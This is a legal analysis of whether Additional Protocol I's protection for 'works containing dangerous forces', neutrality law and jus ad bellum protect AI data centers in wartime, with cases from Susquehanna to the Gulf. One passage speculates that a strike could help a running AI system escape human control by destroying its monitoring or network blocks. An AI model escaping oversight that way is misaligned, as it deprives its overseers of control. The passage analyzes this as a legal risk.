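Additional Protocol I forbids most attacks on a few kinds of structure, even when an army is using them. Article 56 gives this special protection to "works or installations containing dangerous forces". It almost certainly doesn't cover a site that runs very powerful AI, though some people might see such a site as containing dangerous forces. The article does matter for data centers next to nuclear plants, where technology companies have begun to look for electricity.

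### The article, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations, even if they are military objectives, when the attack "may cause the release of dangerous forces" and resulting severe civilian losses. The same ban covers other military objectives at or near these works, because a bomb aimed at a barracks could wreck the cooling system of a nearby reactor.

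Zeith and Giorgou (2022), two legal advisers at the ICRC, stress in *Dangerous forces* that Article 56 differs from the proportionality rule. If a release and severe losses are foreseeable, no military advantage can outweigh them. Zeith and Giorgou read the word "may" in the article as putting the burden on the attacker to establish that the attack can't have these consequences. The losses can include fatal illnesses that appear years later.

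Suppose a strike near a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release that would kill 5,000 people. The expected loss is five deaths, or 50 points on the scale used earlier for Hall B. A commander applying only proportionality might accept that risk on the first night of an offensive, when up to 240 points of harm were tolerable. Under Article 56 the commander would have to call off the strike, unless the chance was too remote to count as one that "may" cause a release, and the article sets no minimum probability.

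Under paragraph 2, a nuclear plant loses its special protection only if it provides electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A military objective near a plant or dam loses its special protection if its own use meets the same test.

A dam or dyke can lose its special protection only if it also meets an extra condition, that it is used for "other than its normal function". The drafters understood that function as holding back water. A dam that drives turbines for an army therefore keeps its protection however much electricity the army takes, although the powerhouse may be a separate military objective nearby. Nuclear plants lack this safeguard because generating electricity is their normal function.

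Under paragraph 3, the ordinary rules still apply after special protection ends, and the attacker must also take "all practical precautions" against a release. Zeith and Giorgou find it difficult to imagine an attack that spreads radioactive contamination and still complies with proportionality. Paragraph 4 bans reprisals against the works and nearby military objectives.

Paragraph 5 requires the parties to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near the works. South Vietnam wanted to forbid this outright, but the softer wording was kept. A state may still station weapons there solely to defend the works, if those weapons can only repel attacks.

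Paragraph 6 urges states to conclude further agreements to protect such works, and states might do the same for data centers. Paragraph 7 lets states mark the works with three bright orange circles in a row, but unmarked works have the same protection. Painting the circles on a data center would not protect it, and deliberately misusing the sign can be a grave breach, the Protocol's term for its most serious violations.

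### Why data centers are not on the list

The ICRC meant the list of protected works to be exhaustive. Many of the experts it consulted wanted complete immunity for all works containing dangerous forces, while others thought this impracticable because armies would use some of them. The ICRC describes its 1973 draft as a compromise, which banned attacks on "dams, dykes and nuclear generating stations" without exception but did not extend this immunity to other works.

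Several states tried to widen the list at the diplomatic conference in Geneva. The *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (Swiss Federal Political Department, 1978) include proposals by Romania, by Belgium and the Netherlands, and by a group of mostly Arab states to replace "namely" with "such as". Australia wanted to invite states to agree on protection for any works whose destruction would release "dangerous or destructive forces". Egypt's delegate argued that the article should cover new installations that modern technology might produce, and India asked to add hydroelectric stations.

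If "such as" had stayed in the text, a lawyer could now plausibly argue that the article covers some AI sites. But Canada and the United States wanted less protection, and each proposed a text that would have allowed attacks when the military advantage was great enough. The American delegate warned that the article must not become a cover for gaining military advantage. The negotiators could agree on a text only after limiting it to the three kinds of works and their surroundings. The ICRC had offered a short list in return for a ban without exceptions, but states kept the list short and still added exceptions.

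This history makes it hard to argue that the drafters failed to think about future technology. The argument that the meaning of generic treaty terms can evolve has some force for a word like "object", but it doesn't help here because "nuclear electrical generating station" is not a generic term. According to Just Security, the article doesn't cover nuclear enrichment or research facilities. Osirak, a research reactor, would not have been covered even if it had been running when Israel bombed it.

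The ICRC recommends that states apply the rules for dams and nuclear plants to chemical plants and oil refineries too. This would be sensible, because damage to those sites can also release something deadly. But if covering refineries requires extending the rules, covering data centers would too.

### Could a strike release a dangerous AI?

A supporter of the analogy could point out that the ICRC, in explaining its 1973 draft, described the danger as the release of "natural or artificial elements". The supporter could argue that an AI capable of helping terrorists make a biological weapon is an artificial element, and that the data center's security system contains it as a concrete dome contains a reactor. A missile that broke the containment could then endanger people far away.

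The analogy is much weaker if the danger lies in the model's weights. Water from a broken dam can kill people without any further human action, but a missile strike on a data center wouldn't copy the weights. It might break open the building and let a thief take a storage drive. Someone would still have to decrypt the files if the company had encrypted them, find suitable chips and decide to use the model to hurt people.

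The danger might instead come from a running AI system that tries to escape human control. A strike could help it escape by destroying the equipment that monitors it or blocks its access to the internet. But the strike would have to leave the system's chips, power, cooling and at least one network connection working, and the system would have to find other computers able to run it. This is possible in principle, particularly if the monitoring equipment is in a separate building, but most strikes would be far more likely to shut the system down.

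Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a strike that cuts off cooling can cause a release of radioactive material without any further action. Bombing a reactor therefore creates the danger that Article 56 is meant to prevent. Chips stop calculating when they lose power, so bombing a data center that runs a dangerous AI would usually remove the danger, at least until somebody restored a backup.

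The analogy fits some cyber operations better, because an attacker can disable the safety controls and leave all the hardware running. Even then, the text of Article 56 doesn't apply, so only the ordinary rules on proportionality and constant care would limit the attacker.

The diesel and batteries at a data center are dangerous in a more ordinary sense, but a large chemical plant holds far more hazardous material and isn't on the list either.

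Stretching Article 56 to cover AI would also reward armies for placing military systems beside dangerous models. The article protects works even when they are military objectives, so an army could run its targeting system at a frontier AI site and claim near-immunity because another model in the building was dangerous. Its claim would be stronger if that model were more dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat the same danger as a reason for rivals to disable a site, so states are unlikely to agree that it justifies special protection.

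### A data center beside a reactor or below a dam

Even without Article 56, the law forbids attacks on a data center that serves only civilians. The article matters when military work turns a data center near a nuclear plant into a military objective. An enemy could normally bomb the building, subject to proportionality and precautions, but Article 56 forbids the attack if it may damage the plant and cause a radioactive release with severe civilian losses.

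The article doesn't define "the vicinity" in meters. In practice the weapon matters as much as the distance. If a military data hall stands 500 meters from a reactor, attacking it with a salvo of heavy missiles might be unlawful, while using a small drone that could damage only the hall's rooftop chillers might be lawful. Zeith and Giorgou say the attacker should also consider the plant's physical condition, whether its safety systems work, whether it has enough qualified staff and how many people live nearby. A strike that was lawful in the first week of a war could therefore be prohibited a year later, if the plant had become short of staff and spare parts.

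An attack can also cause a release of radioactive material indirectly, by interrupting a nuclear plant's water or electricity. A plant needs power for cooling even when it is not generating any, and it normally takes that power from the grid. If the plant and the data center share a switchyard, attacking the switchyard may be more likely to cause a release than attacking the data halls. An attacker might therefore be allowed to hit a hall with a small weapon but forbidden to cut off the hall's electricity by attacking the switchyard.

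Article 56 gives the hall little protection against cyber operations. Disabling the army's servers would not endanger a reactor whose control systems are on a separate network. The attacker would need to be confident that the networks are separate and that the plant would remain safe if a very large customer suddenly stopped drawing power.

Article 56 applies slightly differently to dams. If a data center stands in a valley ten kilometers downstream of a dam, bombing the data center can't breach the dam, so Article 56 doesn't protect it from bombs. It does prohibit the enemy from breaching the dam to flood the data center. A data center built against the foot of the dam might be protected from both bombing and flooding.

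An army could exploit this protection by moving its computing next to a reactor, but it has a duty under paragraph 5 to avoid doing so. According to Zeith and Giorgou, the duty isn't absolute, but armies should in principle not do this. An army that has no alternative should choose a site near the plant over one inside it, if feasible. Armies can rarely say they have no alternative for cloud computing, since they can ask the provider to run the work on another campus. Like Article 58, paragraph 5 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", so it is doubtful whether the duty binds a state at peace.

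The rule on defensive weapons would also be hard to apply. Air defenses that protect only the reactor are allowed, and the enemy may not attack them. If they also protect a military data hall next door, defending the plant is no longer their sole purpose. Zeith and Giorgou note that crews may struggle to tell whether an aircraft is attacking the plant or flying past it to another target. If the data hall were just beyond the reactor, telling the difference would be nearly impossible.

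### When a nuclear plant powers military computing

In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant, which has two reactors and a capacity of about 2,500 megawatts. The original plan was to connect the campus directly to the plant. In June 2025 Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, announced that it would supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts and that the power would in future go through the public grid.

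Suppose that during a war, 100 megawatts of computing on this campus ran target recognition for American forces every day, and that Article 56 applied even though the United States has not joined the Protocol.

The plant's support would be regular, because the army would use the computing daily. An occasional overflow job from another site would not be enough. The support would probably also be significant, though this is less clear because 100 megawatts is only 4% of the plant's capacity. Zeith and Giorgou ask whether the support has an important effect on the military operation, and a small share of the plant's output could still have one. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts runs about 67,000 chips, and losing them could seriously slow an air campaign.

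Showing that the support is direct is much harder. Zeith and Giorgou require a close and immediate link to military operations. In their view, a plant doesn't give direct support by feeding a shared grid, even if the army relies on that grid, or by supplying arms factories. Susquehanna would therefore keep its special protection under the 2025 arrangement.

Under the original plan, an attacker could have argued that a dedicated connection made the support direct. The defender would reply that the support was indirect, because the electricity only powered a data hall, which in turn helped the army as an arms factory does. I think the better answer depends on what the hall does, since I find no reason in the text to treat all data halls alike. Training a model for later use resembles making weapons. Sending targets to aircraft minute by minute is closer to running a radar station, and a plant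 wired straight to a radar station probably does support military operations directly.

Even then, the attacker would have to show that striking the plant was the only feasible way to end the support. It could hardly do so at Susquehanna, because it could instead cut the power lines to the campus, hit the campus's own transformers or try to disable the servers. Zeith and Giorgou also suggest a warning with a time limit, as the law requires before an attack on a hospital that has lost its protection. If the campus draws on the grid, destroying the reactors might not stop the computing, because other power stations could replace their output.

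The data hall is more likely than the reactors to lose its special protection. Target recognition supports operations directly, and if the hall has its own generators and several fiber routes, attacking the building may be the only feasible way to stop that support. The attacker would still have to take all practical precautions against a release, which means using a weapon whose effects won't reach the reactors. The advisers think the decision to treat protection as lost should be made at the highest levels of command.

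### What "particular care" requires

In a war involving the United States, Susquehanna would have to depend on customary law for protection. The ICRC's study of customary law found that attackers must take "particular care" with dams, dykes, nuclear power plants and installations near them, to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. Just Security describes this rule as less rigorous than the treaty rule, but only the customary rule binds states outside the Protocol.

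The duty of particular care mainly affects how an attacker applies the ordinary rules. The attacker must take the unusual danger into account when it chooses a weapon and assesses proportionality. In the earlier example of a strike with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release, it would have to look for a way to reduce that chance. If it found none, customary law might still allow the strike for a large enough military advantage.

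The treaty and customary rules would seldom lead to different results for a direct hit on a working reactor, since the likely harm would outweigh almost any military advantage. They differ most when the risk is small but real, as it would be in many strikes on a neighboring data hall. A military data hall beside a nuclear plant therefore gets much less protection from its location in a war governed by customary law than in one governed by the treaty.

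The Pentagon's law of war manual permits attacks on works containing dangerous forces if the attacks follow the ordinary rules, though the potential harm may call for extra precautions. This is close to the text the United States proposed in 1975. Britain and France joined the Protocol, but declared at the time that they could not guarantee absolute protection to installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort.

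The treaty rule would not protect the United Arab Emirates' nuclear plant at Barakah from an Iranian attack either, because Iran has not joined the Protocol. It also would not protect Iran's plant at Bushehr in a war with the United States or Israel.

The ban on reprisals has the same limit. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy one Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and his statement made no exception for Bushehr. Just Security concluded that carrying out the threat would be unlawful unless the target was a military objective, because the United States did not meet the conditions for a reprisal. That conclusion rests on customary law because paragraph 4 binds neither country.

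### Attacks on and near nuclear plants

Article 56 binds both Russia and Ukraine, but their war has repeatedly put nuclear plants at risk. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. In April 2024 drones struck the site, and one hit the dome over a reactor. In autumn 2025 the plant went about a month without outside power and relied on diesel generators for cooling. Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid have also forced other nuclear plants to reduce their output.

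In February 2025 a drone pierced the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. The plant stopped generating electricity in 2000, so the list of specially protected sites, read literally, may no longer include it, despite all the radioactive material there. In August 2025, according to Russia, its air defenses shot down a Ukrainian drone, which then damaged a transformer at the Kursk nuclear plant.

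None of these incidents caused a major release of radiation, but this is weak evidence that the attackers obeyed the law, because it was due partly to reactors' strong buildings and backup systems and partly to luck. The worst breach of the special protection was probably the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023, which flooded towns and farmland along the lower Dnipro. Russia controlled the dam at the time, and each side blamed the other.

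After the drone strikes on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Russia and Ukraine accused each other, and neither claimed a right to hit a reactor. Their denials suggest that the rule protecting nuclear plants still has some authority. Both countries have been far more open about their strikes on data centers.

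## What if the data center stands in a third country?

The country a data center is in can matter as much as its immediate surroundings. An army can rent computing power almost anywhere, and UNIDIR warns that a state at war might feel compelled to attack data centers far from the fighting to stop its enemy from using them.

The belligerent would have to determine whether the data center is a military objective, which depends on its use and purpose, as it would anywhere. It would separately have to determine whether it may use force on the host state's territory at all. That depends on *jus ad bellum* and the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out of it.

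Suppose country A is fighting country B and runs its target recognition software on rented servers. If the servers are in A, B can attack them under the ordinary targeting rules. If they are in country C, which is not in the war, they help A's army just as much, but B would have to strike inside a country that hasn't attacked it.

| Position of the host state | Data center that serves only civilians | Data center that works for the enemy's forces |
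|---|---|---|
| Fighting on the enemy's side | Attack unlawful | Can be a lawful target, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| Neutral, and stops military use | Attack unlawful | No reason for an attack once the host ends the use |
| Neutral, but allows military use | Attack unlawful | Attack lawful only if *jus ad bellum* also permits force in the host state, which is disputed |

### What a neutral state has to do

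In *Neutrality in the Sky*, Zoboli and Peetam (2026) write that a neutral state must treat both sides alike, stay out of the fighting, and keep either side from using its territory for military purposes. The last duty, prevention, matters most for data centers.

A state that neglects this duty doesn't automatically join the war. Zoboli and Peetam use the legal scholar Alexander Wentker's test, under which a state becomes a party to an existing conflict if it coordinates its decisions with the side it is helping and does something connected with the fighting that directly harms the enemy. A government that merely lets a foreign army rent servers would not meet this test, but one whose own officers ran the model and sent the results to that army's artillery probably would.

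Lawyers disagree about what to call a state that helps one side without joining in. In *Gulf States and Iran*, Redaelli and Bultrini (2026) accept an intermediate status called non-belligerency, and give the example of Italy and Germany, which let American forces use their bases and airspace during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Others speak of "qualified neutrality", which allows a neutral state to help the victim of aggression. In *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, Tang (2026) argues that every state outside an international armed conflict must start from neutrality, even if it thinks one side is using force illegally. She accepts exceptions where duties under the UN Charter take precedence or something else excuses a breach of neutrality.

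Tang's view is hard to reconcile with the fact that many states have openly supplied weapons to Ukraine. But the disagreement matters less for data centers than it seems, because the UN Charter still protects a state that violates its duties of neutrality against the use of force.

### The 1907 rules

The main treaty is the 1907 *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (Hague Convention V). Article 1 makes neutral territory "inviolable". Belligerents may not move troops, munitions or supplies across it, and the neutral state must not let them.

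Article 3 bans belligerents from setting up a radio station "or other apparatus" on neutral territory to communicate with their forces on land or sea. It also bans them from using a station they built there before the war if it is purely military and closed to public messages. These rules would cover an army's private relay center in a neutral country, but not a commercial cloud site, because a company built the site and the public can use it.

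Articles 7 and 8 are more permissive. A neutral state does not have to stop private companies from exporting weapons to either side. It also does not have to restrict the belligerents' use of "telegraph or telephone cables or of wireless telegraphy apparatus", whether these belong to the state or to private owners. Under Article 9, any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides, and it must make sure that companies owning the cables and radio equipment also treat both sides equally.

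The Convention applies as a treaty only if all the belligerents have joined it. Kudrin (2026) points out in *The U.S.-Iran War* that the Gulf states have not. Many scholars, however, consider neutrality law customary law.

Inviolability may also matter when a belligerent's data center is on its own territory, because the data center may serve people in neutral countries. According to the Digital Economic Security Lab, about 11% of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan appeared to use Yandex for email in 2025. CCDCOE's *Neutrality* reports that France wants belligerents to refrain from harming digital infrastructure in neutral states, and that Costa Rica extends this to incidental harm that belligerents can reasonably expect. The Tallinn experts were more flexible and thought states would be unlikely to let trivial effects rule out an otherwise lawful attack. A strike on Yandex probably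 doesn't violate Tajikistan's neutrality merely by causing an email outage there, because the outage leaves the computers in Tajikistan undamaged.

### Does the telegraph rule cover computing?

If Article 8 covers cloud computing, a neutral state may let an army run its targeting system in a local data center, as long as it would let the other side do the same. If the article covers only data transmission, the neutral state may have to stop it.

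Most of the Tallinn experts agreed that a belligerent can use a "public, internationally and openly accessible network such as the Internet" for military purposes without violating neutrality. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) notes that the experts based this on Article 8 but didn't explain why the network must be public and open. One possible reason comes from the 1907 conference, where the delegate Colonel Borel said the article dealt with equipment whose operation "for the transmission of news, has the character of a public service".

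Borel's remark supports a narrow reading. A telegraph company delivers the message it receives, whereas a data center running target recognition turns drone images into a list of targets, which is a new military product. A public cloud resembles a public service in that almost anyone can buy access to it, but it does much more than transmit messages.

The experts also disagreed about cyber weapons, meaning code intended to injure people or damage things. Most thought a neutral state must stop a belligerent from sending such code through its networks if the state knows about the transmission and can end it. A minority thought Article 8 permits the transmission, and the United States and France share that view. But even the minority view concerns data passing through a country, so it is little help in judging an army that keeps its software running there.

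Several governments distinguish between using a neutral state's networks to communicate and using its digital infrastructure for other military purposes. The Czech Republic says that a neutral state may not let a belligerent use "any cyber infrastructure located within its territory" for military purposes, but makes an exception for public networks such as the internet. France says a neutral state must prevent belligerents from using digital infrastructure on its territory, but need not stop them from using its networks to communicate. Costa Rica's position is similar. None of the three governments mentions AI, but running an AI model for an army is hard to describe as communication.

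The best argument for a broader reading comes from Article 7. A private company in a neutral country may sell an army 10,000 chips and ship them to the front, so it seems odd that it may not rent the army the same chips at home. But the enemy can attack chips at the front, while it may not cross a neutral border to attack chips that the army uses remotely. The duty of prevention is meant to rule out that kind of sanctuary.

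Article 8 is therefore best read as covering only the movement of data. That doesn't settle whether a neutral state may allow military computing, because the Swiss delegation noted in 1907 that Articles 6 to 9 were clarifications, not a complete list of what is allowed. A duty to stop such computing has to come from the general duty of prevention, and states have not agreed how far that duty extends. It seems strongest for a model that is directing fire and weakest for a backup of an army's payroll.

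Ownership also matters, because the freedom to trade under Article 7 belongs to private companies. Another 1907 convention, on naval war, forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent with "war material of any kind whatever", directly or indirectly. If a state-owned company rents computing to an army for targeting, the neutral state may be supplying war material itself.

### When the neutral state does not stop it

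If country B learns that a data center in neutral country C runs A's targeting system, it should first tell C and ask C to end the use, since C may not know about it. Austria accepts that constant monitoring would be excessive and might violate human rights, but it expects a neutral state to act on military cyber activity that it knows or should know about.

A working government can usually solve the problem by ordering the provider to close A's account. If C refuses, B can take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make another state comply with its obligations. B might suspend a treaty with C, for example, or use a cyber operation to block A's account without damaging the servers. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Nearly all the Western states that have addressed the point agree that countermeasures may not involve force, though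 Cordey and Kohler list Israel as an exception.

Older neutrality law gave B more freedom. According to the manual on air and missile warfare, which Kudrin quotes, a belligerent may use the force needed to end a serious violation of neutrality if it has no "feasible and timely alternative". But the UN Charter now restricts the use of force and prevails over earlier treaties. The British military manual accordingly says that a belligerent's right to act against enemy forces in a neutral country depends on the ordinary rules of *jus ad bellum*.

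Under those rules, B would normally need to claim self-defense, but C has not attacked it. B would therefore have to argue that its right to defend itself against A extends to A's operations in C because C is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. States have used this argument mostly against armed groups, as the United States did when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent.

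Supporters of the argument say that without it, an attacker could operate safely from a neighbor's territory while its victim had to endure the attacks. Critics reply that Article 51 of the Charter contains no such exception, and that the argument would let powerful states decide for themselves when a weaker state has failed in its duties. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* (1986) that supplying weapons or logistical support to rebels is not an armed attack. By the same reasoning, renting out servers would not be an armed attack either, so B could not treat C as an attacker. The law is unsettled on whether B could still hit A's operations in C.

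The argument for force is strongest when the neutral territory is essential to an attack already under way. In the second part of their article, Redaelli and Bultrini would allow a state to strike foreign bases in a host country if the bases provide "indispensable launch, command, and support functions" and disabling them would materially impede the attack. A data center might occasionally meet this test, for instance if missile crews depended on it for minute-by-minute targeting.

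B's self-defense argument for bombing the data center in C would fail if A could quickly move the computing work home. Lawyers disagree about whether this kind of redundancy stops a data center from being a military objective, but it matters more in *jus ad bellum*, because a state acting in self-defense must show that force is necessary. If A's targeting system would be running again in its own capital within an hour, bombing the data center in C would do very little to defend B.

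Who started the war also matters here, unlike in targeting law. If B is the aggressor, it has no right of self-defense, so it can't lawfully bomb the data center in C, however much the servers help A's army.

### Amazon's sites and the American bases

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait said they were not parties to the war between the United States and Iran. The UAE added that it would not allow hostile military action against Iran from its territory or provide logistical support for it. But the Gulf states host large American bases, and strict neutrality is almost impossible for them because it would require closing the bases and interning the troops.

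In a letter to the UN, Iran claimed self-defense. According to Redaelli and Bultrini, international legal opinion has strongly rejected the American justification for attacking Iran. On that view, Iran had a right to defend itself against the United States, and it could probably strike Gulf bases from which American forces were launching attacks. If American forces used the bases only to move troops, weapons and fuel, Iran could demand that the host states stop helping and could take countermeasures, but it could not use force against them.

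Redaelli and Bultrini say that attacks on other infrastructure would need a "much more demanding assessment". On the public evidence, Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the UAE would almost certainly fail it. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. A state can hardly show that it needed to destroy a building to stop an attack if it didn't know whether the building was connected to it.

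Lottaz takes a harsher view of the host states in *Gulf Limbo*, arguing that they became co-belligerents by hosting bases from which the United States attacked Iran. He compares them with Panama, which leased land to American forces during the Second World War. Panama had also declared war, so the comparison fits poorly with states that say they are neutral. Even if Lottaz is right, Iran could attack only military objectives in those states, and an American base in Abu Dhabi doesn't make a data center elsewhere in the city a military objective.

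The strikes started an armed conflict between Iran and the UAE, so a data center that works for the UAE's armed forces can become a military objective for Iran, although this doesn't make Iran's decision to use force lawful. But the strikes may also have weakened Iran's position. Austria holds that a state's neutral duties cease to apply when it is the victim of an armed attack. If so, the UAE was then free to open its data centers to American forces, which Iran had accused it of doing.

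Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, compares Amazon's position with that of a British company whose telegraph cables the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. The company's contracts required it to carry Spanish government messages, and in 1923 a tribunal refused it compensation. Abuwasel thinks private claims over the 2026 strikes would probably fail too. But the cables served Cuba, then a Spanish colony, so the case shows that neutral ownership doesn't protect equipment serving the enemy in enemy territory. Amazon's buildings were in countries that said they were neutral, which should make a claim against Iran somewhat stronger, though collecting the money would be very difficult.

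### A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

The same questions will be more serious for the large AI sites planned in the Gulf. Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi through a US-UAE partnership, is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, about five times the power available to Colossus 2's computing equipment.

American backing doesn't make Stargate UAE American territory or a military site. The Czech Republic says that infrastructure in a neutral state is neutral regardless of who owns it, as long as belligerents don't use it for their operations. If Stargate UAE trains commercial models and serves the public, an enemy of the United States may not bomb it, just as it may not bomb an American hotel in Dubai.

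Suppose instead that the UAE is neutral in a future war and American forces use 50 megawatts of the campus to choose targets. That is 1% of the campus's planned power, enough to run about 33,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. The halls housing these chips could be military objectives. The UAE should stop the American forces from using them this way once it learns of it, and the enemy should ask the UAE to do so before considering force.

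If the UAE refused, the enemy would need to show that the United States was attacking it and that those 50 megawatts were essential to the attack. The second point would be hard to prove unless the delay from sending data to the United States made a real difference, because American forces have a great deal of computing at home. Any force would also have to be limited to stopping the campus's contribution to the attack. The enemy could not justify destroying the other 99% on the ground that it was also American.

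The UAE could reduce the risk by refusing to let any foreign army use the campus during a war and checking that operators comply. If the UAE put its own officers in a joint targeting team at the campus, it could become a party to the war and lose the protection of neutrality altogether.

### Israeli intelligence on Dutch servers

Israel's Unit 8200 stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and reportedly ran an OpenAI language model there, according to Just Security. Whether the Netherlands violated its neutrality depends on which war Unit 8200 used the servers for.

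The law of neutrality applies to wars between states. Some scholars want to extend it to wars with armed groups, but Tang and others reject this. If Israel used the phone calls only against Hamas, and that conflict does not count as one between states, the Netherlands had no duties as a neutral state. It could still be responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restrain Becomes Complicity* explains that this rule is separate from neutrality, which forbids military support for either side even if the recipient does nothing unlawful.

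Israel also fought a 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, while the unit still had access to the servers. Neutrality law did apply to that war. No public evidence shows that the unit used the Dutch servers against Iran, but if it did and the Dutch government knew, then on the narrow reading of Article 8 the government should have stopped that use.

The broad reading also bears on what Microsoft did next because, as Cordey and Kohler point out, if Article 8 covers a technology, Article 9 must cover it too. During a war between Israel and Iran, the Netherlands would have to make sure that Microsoft treated both sides equally. Microsoft could not cut off Israel's intelligence service while still serving Iran's, or the reverse. The Dutch government took a similar position in 2019, writing that a state may not deny one side access to "its IT systems" while allowing the other to use them. On the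 narrow reading, the Netherlands can avoid the problem by keeping both sides' military computing out.

The case also shows how weak an "unwilling or unable" argument would normally be against a country like the Netherlands. Microsoft ended the unit's access without anyone using force. An Iranian missile strike on the data center would have been an attack on the Netherlands, and Iran could not have called the strike necessary without first asking the Dutch government to act.

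### Ukrainian data abroad

The government and banking systems that Ukraine moved abroad in 2022, mainly to American cloud providers, were probably mostly civilian. Population registers and bank accounts don't become military just because their country is at war, and a data center that holds them in another country is a civilian object for the same reasons as one in Kyiv.

RUSI reports that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, runs on the public cloud. Russia could treat a data center in Ukraine that hosted Delta as a military objective. To strike one in another European country, Russia would also need a right to use force there. It has no such right, because it is the aggressor and can't claim self-defense against Ukraine.

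In Tang's view, every state outside the war must be neutral unless a specific exception applies, so a government that knowingly lets Ukraine run Delta on its territory may still be violating a duty it owes Russia. Supporters of qualified neutrality would say the host state is allowed to help the victim of aggression. Even if Tang is right, Russia could claim at most a right to countermeasures that don't involve force.

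Moving military computing abroad therefore protects a victim legally more than it protects an aggressor. If Russia ran its missile targeting from a data center in a neutral country, and that country refused to stop it, Ukraine could at least make the "unwilling or unable" argument. In practice, either side would also have to consider who might defend the host. The Digital Economic Security Lab adds that a state moving its systems abroad needs allies it can trust, since the host government or the cloud company could cut off its access.

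### What a data embassy protects against

A data embassy is a site abroad where a state keeps its own data and systems under an agreement that gives them protections like those of an embassy. Estonia has one in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. RUSI cites it as an example of how a state can make its digital services more resilient by not relying on its own territory alone.

The protection works mainly against the host state. Luxembourg's police can't search the servers without Estonia's consent, and a court can't seize them to pay a creditor. Ukraine's emergency move did not provide this protection, because a state that only rents space from a foreign company depends on that company and on the local courts. If an enemy occupied Estonia, the government could still have its land registry and population records.

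However, an embassy is not the territory of the state that sends it. A missile that hit Estonia's servers in Luxembourg would hit Luxembourg's territory. The main legal obstacle to firing it would be Luxembourg's protection under the UN Charter, which covers an ordinary data center equally. An agreement between two states also can't bind a third. If the attacker and the host state were already at war, the site would have the same protection as any other civilian object and would lose it if it became a military objective.

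Diplomatic status might protect a data embassy from measures milder than an attack. Cordey and Kohler note that countermeasures must respect diplomatic inviolability, so an enemy could not lawfully hack an embassy's files to punish its host. But a data embassy is usually a set of racks in a data center rather than a diplomatic mission, and other states may not accept that the rule covers it.

Military use of a data embassy would create a legal problem for a neutral host. Suppose Estonia were at war and ran an army command system from its data embassy in Luxembourg. If Luxembourg were neutral in that war, the system might well violate the 1907 ban on belligerents having their own military communication stations on neutral territory, and Luxembourg would have to stop it. But Luxembourg has promised not to enter the site without permission, so it might be unable to find out what the servers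 were being used for. A host that wants to stay neutral should therefore insist on an agreement that forbids military use and lets it cut off the site's power or network connection if the other state breaks that term.

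## Could this law support a pledge not to attack AI data centers?

The protection of a data embassy depends on a promise by the host state, which does not prevent an enemy attack. A non-attack pledge might, because the enemy state itself would promise not to attack a defined class of AI data centers. The law of armed conflict sets a minimum, so states are free to promise more restraint than it requires.

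### What a pledge would add

In wartime, the law already forbids attacks on a data center that does only civilian work. A pledge covering only such sites would mostly repeat that rule, but it could settle a few disputed points. For example, the United States could promise not to treat AI revenue as a reason for an attack, and states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Iran, could give up reprisals against civilian AI sites.

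A pledge would make more difference to sites that are lawful targets. If an army uses a commercial data hall to schedule its spare parts, its enemy may be entitled to bomb the hall, subject to the rules on precautions and proportionality. A state could still promise not to attack such halls.

States could also pledge not to erase or corrupt model weights. They could do so without agreeing on whether data are objects or whether disabling a computer is an attack.

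In peacetime, the UN Charter already prohibits bombing another country's data center, but states disagree about how the law treats milder sabotage. CEOBS mentions an attempted arson reported at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October 2026, and claims that Russia commissioned it. The arsonists were more likely targeting equipment for the satellite network Starlink than the data center itself. A pledge could cover attacks by hired arsonists without anyone having to decide whether a small fire amounts to a use of force.

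### Proposals so far

No government appears to have proposed a pledge specifically for AI data centers. Calls for protection have come mainly from a technology company, campaigners and researchers, and most of these calls are less specific than a pledge would have to be.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made an early proposal of this kind. *Here's Why Microsoft President Wants a Digital Geneva Convention* (Vanian, 2017) reported that he wanted governments to jointly pledge to protect civilians from state cyberattacks. After the Gulf strikes, Smith called for strong international rules to protect civilian infrastructure, including data centers, according to Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*. Microsoft has an obvious interest in such rules because it has data centers in the UAE, Qatar and Israel. It also reserves some American data centers for the Pentagon, and a rule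 about "civilian infrastructure" would not obviously cover those.

SMEX takes the strongest position, that data centers should not be lawful targets. But it also wants governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets", so it concedes that they can. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centers to the electric grid and sewage systems. The comparison illustrates how much civilians depend on data centers, but it doesn't support immunity, because a power station can also become a military objective.

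Buzatu proposes a process modelled on the Montreux Document, in which a group of states set out existing law and good practices on private military and security companies in 2008. States, armed forces, companies and civil society would work out how the law applies when military AI runs on private clouds, including what providers must do and how anyone could audit them. The Montreux Document created no new legal obligations, so a similar text on data centers would mostly clarify the protection they already have.

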